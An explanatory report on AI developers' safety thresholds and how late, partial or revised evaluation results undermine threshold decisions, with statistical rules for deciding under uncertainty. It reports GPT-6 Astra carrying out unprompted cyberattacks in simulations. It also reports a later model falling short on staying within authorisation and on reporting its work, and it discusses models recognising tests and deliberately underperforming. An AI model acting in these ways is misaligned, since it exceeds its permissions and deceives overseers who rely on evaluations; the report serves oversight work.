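# Compute and capability thresholds for AI when evaluation results are late, partial or revised

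## What a pre-committed threshold is

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some of the governments that regulate them, decide in advance when a model needs extra precautions. They set thresholds, which are levels of training computation or model capability at which duties apply. A trigger is the rule for when evidence about a threshold creates a duty to act. Most of the duties concern safeguards, meaning security against theft of the model, limits on who can use it and for what, and monitoring of that use. A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating its thresholds, tests and safeguards.

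A trigger is usually part of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will hold the model back until they are. The developer can keep that commitment only if someone knows whether the model has capability X when the decision is due.

### The parts of a trigger

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a hypothetical commitment whose parts recur in most real triggers. The capability measured is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. The threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the point at which that person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests assuming a person with a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and counting a chance of success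 above 10 percent as substantial.

The rule also specifies what evidence counts, and good evidence is hard to get. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and basic laboratory equipment, give a control group the equipment alone, and count how many in each group made the weapon. That experiment is too dangerous to run. Researchers can run a laboratory study with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but it is expensive and takes months. Or they can ask the model questions about biology, which is quick and cheap but much easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions probably cannot do the real task, but one that passes may or may not be able to. All these tests are capability evaluations, and their results also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance.

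Someone has to read the evidence and formally decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. This decision is called a determination. The company normally makes it under its own framework, though a public authority may make it under a law. A positive determination triggers a duty. In Karnofsky's example, the developer may offer the model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can use to run a copy) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice means pausing development as the model approaches the tripwire.

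The last part of a pre-committed threshold is an exit clause. Karnofsky allows an early, voluntary commitment to lapse if a competitor outside the arrangement is close to building more capable models. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, requires a developer that invokes such a clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is doing so and that its own work is no longer safe.

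### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model that took more than this to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission can also put a model in that class by its own decision, and can amend the threshold as technology changes.

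Developers can count training compute and plan for it before training begins, but it is only a proxy for the capabilities that cause concern. The Act's recitals, as given in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, describe it as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, warns that a compute threshold may miss smaller models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large, harmless ones. The Forum would use the threshold as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

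A capability threshold specifies the dangerous ability itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one in force in 2026 under its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models at this level, Anthropic plans to maintain protections that include automatic filters on dangerous requests, special access for trusted users and controls against theft of the weights.

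This is much closer to the harm but much harder to measure. The policy gives no score above which help counts as significant. A developer could set one, but in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who disagreed about the value of such red lines shared a worry that the more exactly a line is defined, for example as a benchmark score, the further it drifts from the danger it was meant to mark. Capability thresholds also leave out how people will use a model after release, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. The Forum also describes risk thresholds, which limit the estimated probability and size of harm. Aviation regulators use them, with long records of failures to estimate from. AI developers have no such records, and most have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

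### Why commit before the model exists

One reason to fix a threshold early is that a developer would otherwise decide under pressure, after spending a great deal on a finished model, with competitors close and staff who want to release it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that without a rule written beforehand, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc. Some safeguards also take a long time to build, so a developer that waits for proof of danger before starting will be late. Publishing the threshold also lets outsiders judge the developer's conduct against it.

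Conditional promises also have a political advantage. People who expect dangerous AI soon and people who doubt it will ever come can sign the same promise, since the second group expects it to require little beyond testing. METR made this argument in 2023, provided that the evaluations are accurate enough. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. People who make a conditional promise try to avoid this dilemma by agreeing now on what the evidence would have to show.

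Some evidence suggests that such promises change what companies do. Anthropic (2026), looking back on two and a half years of its policy, credits it with pushing the company to develop better filters against weapons-related requests. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that the filters needed work from many departments with other priorities, and that the written standard gave them a common goal. He believes Anthropic would not have become as resistant to misuse without something like it. Karnofsky is an interested party, since he works on the policy at Anthropic and is married to its president, and we cannot observe what the company would have done without a policy. But he also doubts whether this goal deserved all the effort it received, which makes his account easier to believe.

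The same post contains the best case for judging each model as it arrives. People who write a threshold for a future model have to guess what will be dangerous, what will protect against it and what rivals will be doing. If they guess badly, the commitment forces an expensive action that adds little safety, or the wrong action altogether. The commitment can also distort the measurement. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports Anthropic's own argument that it had an incentive not to declare a higher threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

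Karnofsky also objects that there may be no single point at which a model crosses a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single moment that would come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to convince the rest of the world.

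One of the critics who commented under the post argued that a company that can rewrite its promise at any time has not committed to anything. Judging case by case hardly solves that problem, since it lets the same company decide when it has the most interest in a convenient answer. One researcher in the interview study called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is about right, because a fixed rule cannot adapt to what its drafters missed, and the same rigidity makes it hard for a company to argue for an exception.

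The two camps are closer in practice than their argument suggests. Anthropic's 2026 policy still lists capability thresholds in writing, but Anthropic says it can no longer specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed them, or which safeguards will then suffice. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is under control. So a developer can fix some parts of a trigger early and leave others to judgement, and much of the disagreement is over which parts to fix. Missing or mistaken test results are as much a problem for case-by-case judgement as for a fixed rule.

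### From company policies to law

Anthropic published the first safety framework on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it highlighted its commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet its own safety procedures. METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea a week later. In October, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on major AI companies to promptly make detailed if-then commitments to cover the period until regulation was complete. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks.

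At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to do the same. Under the commitments, recorded in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company is to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In the extreme, a company that cannot keep risk below its thresholds must not develop or deploy the model. According to a footnote, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but the footnote gives no method or deadline. That September, Karnofsky published an account of if-then commitments, partly to explain the idea to people outside the field. He hoped that voluntary practice would develop into regulation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published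 frameworks by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds.

Legislators built on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most compute-intensive models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds, and the developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The law lets the developer choose the thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. As quoted by METR, it requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

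In some places, companies are now legally bound to keep commitments that were once voluntary, although they still write most of those commitments themselves. Anthropic, meanwhile, dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, arguing that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals.

### One model, three answers

All these arrangements assume that the decider will have a usable measurement when the decision is due. This assumption can fail. Suppose a developer's rule treats a model as past the threshold if it completes at least 50 of 100 laboratory-planning tasks. The developer must decide on Monday whether to release the model with ordinary safeguards. That morning, an automatic grader reports 46 completed tasks, which is below the threshold, so the developer releases the model.

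Two biologists are meanwhile grading the same answers by hand. By Friday they have graded 60 tasks and counted 31 successes. With 40 tasks left, the final count could be anywhere from 31 to 71, which is too wide a range to apply the rule. They finish two weeks later and find that the automatic grader had rejected seven correct answers. The true count is 53, which puts the model above the threshold. By then the public has been using it for more than two weeks.

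The model stayed the same, but the developer's knowledge of it changed in three ways that call for different rules. A late result does not exist yet when the decision is due, as with the biologists' count on Monday. The trigger then needs a default, which could be to release, wait, or apply the stricter safeguards in the meantime. A partial result covers only some of the tasks, or only some of the abilities that the threshold names, as with the 31 successes on Friday. Whoever makes the decision then has some evidence and must decide how much to infer from it. A revised result replaces an earlier value, as 53 replaced 46. By then somebody has usually acted on the first result, so the rule must specify whether the old decision stands and what to do about a model already in use.

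Real cases often combine these problems. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

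## Why evaluation results are late, partial and later revised

Anthropic's biology trial was slow because it needed human participants. Other tests of a new model take only days. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, describes how the Forum's member companies combine quick and slow tests.

### From checkpoint to published report

Testing can begin during training. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, as it trains, and some developers run automated tests on them, such as measuring how well the model predicts scientific text. Developers cannot tell from the scores whether the model could help someone make a weapon, but an unexpected jump is a reason to plan fuller testing. That normally waits until there is a candidate close to the version the developer means to release.

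Developers can finish the automated comparisons within days, according to the Forum. If the candidate model consistently scores lower than a model already judged safe, they may stop there. Otherwise they test for particular skills that experts believe novices lack and would need to cause serious harm, such as solving problems in laboratory work. These tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. Staff run some of them by hand, analyse the failures and consult experts, and sometimes they improve the elicitation and rerun the tests. Worrying findings add more time.

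Trials with human participants come next, if they happen at all, and take months. The Forum considers them so expensive that developers may do better to run them periodically, to check the general level of risk, than for every release.

Outside testers work on schedules that the developer does not control. METR, which measures how long a task models can complete, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity. It may have no measurement for some time after a release, and it skips some models entirely. Meanwhile, the developer makes its determination and publishes a system card describing the model's tests and safeguards. On the Forum's figures, the developer could have automated and expert results two or three weeks after choosing a candidate, but many of the slower results will come after the release.

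### Late results

Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished a round three days late. This is the best-documented delay and one of the shortest. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic disclosed the lapse and explained that its teams had used the extra days to improve the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. The extension was a reasonable response to a deadline that was lowering the quality of the evidence, but it also gives a model longer to improve between tests.

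Some reports are late because the developer plans to publish them after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Google published a 17-page model card for Gemini 2.5, with eight pages on the most serious risks. Google planned to publish the detailed technical report only after making the model series generally available. Google may have had the results in time for its own decision, but outsiders could not check them until later.

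In 2026, results from an outside test of one of the year's largest releases came out after the model did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Late that month, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study in which the model carried out cyberattacks unprompted, in simulations, at significantly higher rates than two earlier OpenAI models. Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reported the study alongside OpenAI's decision not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had finished its own tests of that version in time. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), the company's head of safety systems said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. These tests concern what a model tends to do, while most capability thresholds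 concern what it can do, but the timing of results matters in the same way for both kinds of test.

### Partial results

Developers sometimes test a different version of a model from the one they release. Some companies test a snapshot and then use automated measurements to check that later training has not changed the model too much. The Forum does not yet consider these methods reliable.

Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google first told the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with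 a separate model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that new model all along. ARC-AGI-2 does not measure danger, but a 53-point jump makes it hard to argue that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations still apply to the update.

The same model can also perform better with more computation at the time of use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, covered the Thinking version but not the more expensive Pro version. Mahajan and a colleague criticised the omission in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), then added a correction saying that Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software that makes several attempts and picks the best. This weakens their criticism but doesn't refute it. OpenAI ran its biology evaluations for GPT-5 on the Pro version too, because the ordinary version was near a threshold and extra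 computation could raise the score.

Evaluation results can omit whole areas of risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law. It promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of human control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) found no such tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had tested both models under its older Preparedness Framework and placed Astra at the highest level for cyberattacks. According to the Midas Project, that older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law.

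An earlier dispute concerned a capability that OpenAI could not measure well. In February 2026 it classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI rejected the accusation, as *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports. It said the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. By Gallagher's account, OpenAI said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. If OpenAI's reading is right, the duty to apply the safeguards depends on a test that does not yet exist in reliable form.

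Even a complete set of tests can miss part of what a model can do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal counts as a failure unless the testers record refusals separately. Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions about dangerous biology but refuses 30 percent of questions, whether or not it knows the answer. Its expected score is 49, but a user who bypassed the refusals would get all 70 answers. The Forum therefore recommends testing a version with the safety restrictions reduced.

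Weak elicitation has a similar effect. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged a substantial underestimate unlikely.

METR measured an effect of this kind when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, the length of task that OpenAI's o3 could complete with a 50% success rate fell by about a sixth, from 94 minutes to 78. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reports that o3 and GPT-4o both had significantly higher success rates under Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them slightly better. Three other models showed no significant difference. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, o3's results were nearly the same, at 116 minutes under Vivaria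 and 119 under Inspect.

Tests also stop being informative when models pass nearly everything, which researchers call saturation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months. Once models reach the top of a test, the developer cannot tell how far their abilities exceed it. Anthropic had this problem with a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

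A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In one programming task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior" and supplied a detail that the task description had never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as evidence that the model had seen the relevant code in training. That exposure helped the model score higher, but the greater worry for a safety threshold is a model that recognises a dangerous-capability test and deliberately does badly, because its score would look the same as inability. Some developers check for this by comparing a model's answers with each other or studying its written reasoning. The Forum also recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores.

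### Revised results

An evaluation can go out of date even if nobody finds a mistake in it. After a release, thousands of users try new prompts and tools, and within months they may get the model to do things that the developer's testers could not. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for this, or treating results as valid only for a limited time. Professional testers improve their methods too. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that in February 2026 it significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Scores from before and after the upgrade are therefore not strictly comparable.

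METR has documented its own revisions unusually well. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its main measure, the time horizon. Testers record or estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then have a model attempt all the tasks several times. They fit a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

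Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. A model with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model works.

In January 2026 METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with version 1.1, which has 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description, the human time estimate or both for another 53. Most of the removed and altered tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. METR also increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

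METR recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some of the others because their developers no longer offered them, and some because they needed major software changes or were too weak to affect the trend. The table gives six of the results in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
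| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |

If a developer had set a threshold at three hours, the revision would have moved GPT-5's estimate from below it to above it. But the original interval already extended to 281 minutes, so the first result did not rule out that GPT-5 was above the threshold. The next section covers how a rule should treat such intervals statistically.

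The revision also made progress look faster. Time-horizon estimates rose for recent models and fell for old ones, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two versions measure slightly different things, though it considers the new set better overall. But a developer that wrote "a three-hour time horizon" into its policy in 2025 would have had to decide which set of tasks it meant.

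Five weeks later METR corrected the calculation itself. Its software had mistakenly included a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with smaller effects on earlier ones, although METR had not retested any model or changed any task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then tried other reasonable modelling choices on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. Excluding the public tasks, about 15 percent of the total, reduced this to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model had done especially well on a few public AI research tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on.

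In one of these checks, the analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved on the model's real performance, yet its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and only a gently sloping curve could fit those failures, which extended the curve further into the long tasks. Without them, the curve could fall more steeply. The horizon at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time nearly doubled, to over two hours. If a developer had set a threshold near ten hours, errors on tasks that take a person a few minutes could have determined whether the model crossed it.

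### The SWE-bench audits

OpenAI found larger faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that it had released in August 2024 after engineers checked them for quality. The company used progress in such work as part of its Preparedness Framework, so the scores mattered for safety as well as marketing. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible for the slow progress.

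OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In one problem, the automatic check required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so correct programs that used any other name failed. Other checks tested for features that nobody had asked for. Since OpenAI chose problems that a strong model found hard, the share of flawed problems in the whole set is probably lower. But 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the full 500. If no honest solution could pass them, even a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent, only slightly above the best models of the time.

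The audit also found that exposure to the answers had inflated scores. The problems and their solutions come from public code, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible from the instructions alone. Nobody could say how far this inflation offset the effect of the faulty checks, which understated the models' ability. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

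OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated review judged 27.4 percent of them broken, and human engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. Some tasks had checks so loose that incomplete work passed. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A developer that tied a threshold to either benchmark would have relied on a test that its publisher or a former supporter later stopped supporting.

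### Random error and systematic error

Some of these errors shrink as testers add tasks. Any set of tasks is a sample, so a model's score depends partly on which tasks happen to be included. When METR enlarged its set, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval is still wide, but adding more long tasks should narrow it further.

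Adding tasks to an evaluation does not correct a fault that affects all of them. Suppose a model can complete 60 percent of the tasks in a field, the threshold is 50 percent, and the grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in five. The model's expected score is then 48 percent. With 100 independent tasks, it still has about a 38 percent chance of reaching 50 percent by luck. With 10,000 tasks, that chance is roughly one in 30,000. The larger test estimates the 48 percent score much more precisely, so it is almost certain to produce a missed crossing, in which the rule treats a model past the threshold as below it.

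Refusals, weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance all lower scores in this way. Systematic errors can also raise scores, as exposure to the answers did in SWE-bench Verified. METR suspects another such error in its own data. Testers probably overestimated how long the longest tasks take humans, which could inflate the best models' horizons by a large but very uncertain amount. METR's confidence intervals do not include this error because they are calculated by resampling the same tasks and attempts. Finding a systematic error requires changing the measurement, for example by reading the rejected answers, as OpenAI's engineers did, or by testing the model again with its refusals removed.

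## Deciding whether an uncertain score has crossed the line

The simplest rule applies the safeguards if a model's measured score is at or above the threshold, but this ignores chance. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent and the test consists of 100 tasks from a large supply of similar ones. The model's true score is the share it would pass if it attempted the whole supply. A model with a true score of exactly 50 percent has reached the threshold, but it has a 46 percent chance of passing 49 tasks or fewer, in which case the rule would not apply the safeguards.

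A longer test does not solve this problem for a model whose true score is exactly at the line. Jiang and Yang (2026) proved a similar result for manufacturing in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*. Manufacturers often approve a production process if an index of how well its output stays within specifications is at least 1.33. Engineers estimate that index from a few dozen parts. If the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval approaches 50 percent as the sample grows. With 32 parts, a process whose true index is within 0.05 of 1.33 gets the wrong decision more than 30 percent of the time. Jiang and Yang also resampled measurements of 880 features of real parts. For most features the decision hardly ever changed, but for about 8 percent it flipped in more than a fifth of the resamples.

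The result comes from factories, but the mathematics applies whenever someone compares a noisy estimate with a fixed line. For a test score, it gives approximately

chance that the score reaches the threshold = Φ(√n × (s − T) / σ)

Here s is the true score, T is the threshold and n is the number of tasks. σ measures how much results vary from task to task, and is about 0.5 for a model that passes half of them. The function Φ comes from the normal distribution and converts a distance from the threshold into a probability. When s equals T, the distance is zero, so the probability is one half for any n. Adding tasks narrows the range of true scores for which the decision is uncertain, but halving that range takes four times as many tasks.

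The formula also gives the rates of missed crossings and false alarms. A false alarm occurs when a model whose true score is below the threshold scores at or above it. On the 100-task test, a model with a true score of 55 percent has a 13 percent chance of a missed crossing, and one with a true score of 45 percent has an 18 percent chance of a false alarm.

### Leaving a margin

A developer can instead demand clear evidence before treating a model as below the threshold. Under a confidence-bound rule, the model counts as below only if

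m + 1.645 × √(m(1 − m)/n) < T

where m is the measured score. The left-hand side is the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the true score. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 50 percent, the model may pass at most 41. A model exactly at the threshold then escapes the safeguards about 4 percent of the time, down from 46.

This rule can also make decisions more stable when testers revise a result. Under the hypothetical three-hour threshold for METR's time horizons, a developer that used the upper end of the interval would have applied the safeguards to GPT-5 both before and after METR changed its tasks. But for o3 the upper end rose from 165 minutes to 201, so the same developer would have had to reverse its decision not to apply them.

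JCGM (2012), the international committee that writes guides to measurement, describes a similar device in JCGM 106, its guide to deciding whether a product meets a specification. The inspector sets an acceptance limit A inside the real limit:

A = T − w

The gap w is called a guard band. Inspectors often set it at 2u, where u is the standard uncertainty of the measurement. With this guard band, if errors follow a normal distribution, an accepted item has at most a 2.3 percent chance of breaking the real limit. On the 100-task test, chance alone makes u about 5 percentage points, so the guard band is 10 points wide and the model may pass at most 40 tasks.

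The uncertainty u should cover systematic errors as well as chance, because leaving them out can mean missing most models that have crossed the line. Take the earlier example of a grader that wrongly rejects one correct answer in five, so that a model with a true score of 60 percent scores about 48. On 100 tasks, a 10-point guard band misses only about 7 percent of such models. With 10,000 tasks, the uncertainty from chance falls to half a point, the guard band shrinks to one point, and the test misses about 98 percent of them. A developer that computes its guard band from the number of tasks alone therefore gets the least protection from its largest test. It needs to add a fixed allowance for faults that affect every task.

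A guard band can also sit on the other side of the threshold, so that a developer applies safeguards only if the score is clearly above it. Police who enforce a speed limit take this approach because they want to be almost certain before they issue a ticket. In JCGM's example, the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has an uncertainty of 2 percent, so police should wait for a reading of 107 to be 99.9 percent sure that the driver broke the limit. On the 100-task test, a developer that wants 95 percent confidence that the model is above the threshold would need at least 59 passes. Scores from 42 to 58 are not clear evidence either way, so a developer that wants proof of danger will release the model, while one that wants proof of safety will hold it back. Anthropic's ambiguous biology results fall into this middle range.

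With the same measuring instrument, an inspector who widens the margin accepts fewer bad items but rejects more good ones. JCGM describes a machine that makes 100 resistors, 90 of them good. An inspector using a narrow guard band accepts 84, only one of which is bad, but 7 of the 16 rejects are good.

### Weighing a missed crossing against a false alarm

The confidence bound and the guard band limit one kind of error without asking what either kind costs. A Bayesian rule includes the costs. Let P be the probability, given the test result, that the model is past the threshold. Treating it as below has an expected cost of P times the cost of a missed crossing. Treating it as past has an expected cost of 1 − P times the cost of a false alarm. Let L, the loss ratio, be the cost of a missed crossing divided by the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as below is then the cheaper choice only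 if

P / (1 − P) ≤ 1 / L

The left-hand side is the odds that the model is past the threshold. If a missed crossing is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, these odds must be no higher than 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1 percent.

The test result is only part of what determines these odds. The developer starts with prior odds O, based on what it knew before the test, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if the model is past the threshold, divided by its probability if the model is below. So the condition becomes

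O × likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / L, or likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives this condition for deciding whether to deploy a model after a clean safety test. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the result must cut the odds by a factor of at least 100. If the prior odds are 1 to 10, a factor of 10 is enough.

The same calculation works for a capability score. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model past the threshold has a true score of 55 percent and one below it has a true score of 45 percent. If the model passes k of 100 tasks, the likelihood ratio is (9/11) raised to the power 100 − 2k. A result of 46 passes gives a ratio of about 0.2, which cuts the odds that the model is past the threshold by a factor of five. Cutting them by the required factor of 100 would take a result of 38 passes or fewer. The table compares this cutoff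 with those of the other rules.

| Rule for 100 tasks and a 50% threshold | Most passes that count as below | Missed crossings at a true score of 55% | False alarms at a true score of 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 49 | 13% | 18% |
| 95% confidence bound | 41 | under 0.5% | 76% |
| Guard band of 2u (chance only) | 40 | under 0.5% | 82% |
| Loss ratio of 100, even prior odds | 38 | under 0.1% | 90% |

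With 100 tasks, the three cautious rules almost eliminate missed crossings, but they impose safeguards on most models slightly below the line. A better measurement reduces both errors. With 1,000 tasks, the confidence-bound rule allows up to 474 passes before requiring safeguards, and the false-alarm rate at a true score of 45 percent falls from 76 percent to about 6 percent. These rates assume a single planned test; a developer that repeats the test until it gets a low score will miss more crossings.

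### How much a clean result proves

Kaur's best-known figures concern a different kind of test. Testers send a model many harmful requests and count how often it produces harmful output. A clean result means that it never did. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which produces harmful output at a rate p, with an acceptable one, which does so at half that rate. After n clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

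((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, this must fall to 1/100. That takes 915 clean trials if p is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The number of trials needed rises in proportion to the rarity of the harm, because even an unsafe model will pass most short tests when the harm is rare.

The task is harder because the acceptable model still produces harmful output, at half the rate. If it never did, 459 clean trials would be enough at a rate of 1 in 100. But developers often claim to have halved a harm rate and rarely claim to have eliminated it.

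Current test sets are large enough to support claims about common harms but far too small for rare ones. The largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions, and AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. An unsafe model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through AdvBench without a single harmful answer 59 percent of the time. After a clean result, a developer that initially put the probability that the model is unsafe at 50 percent would lower it only to about 44 percent. A clean result does establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the harm rate on requests of this kind is below about 1 in 174. That bound is worth reporting, but it gives little reassurance about a rate of 1 in 1,000.

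All these figures assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (c − 1) × ρ

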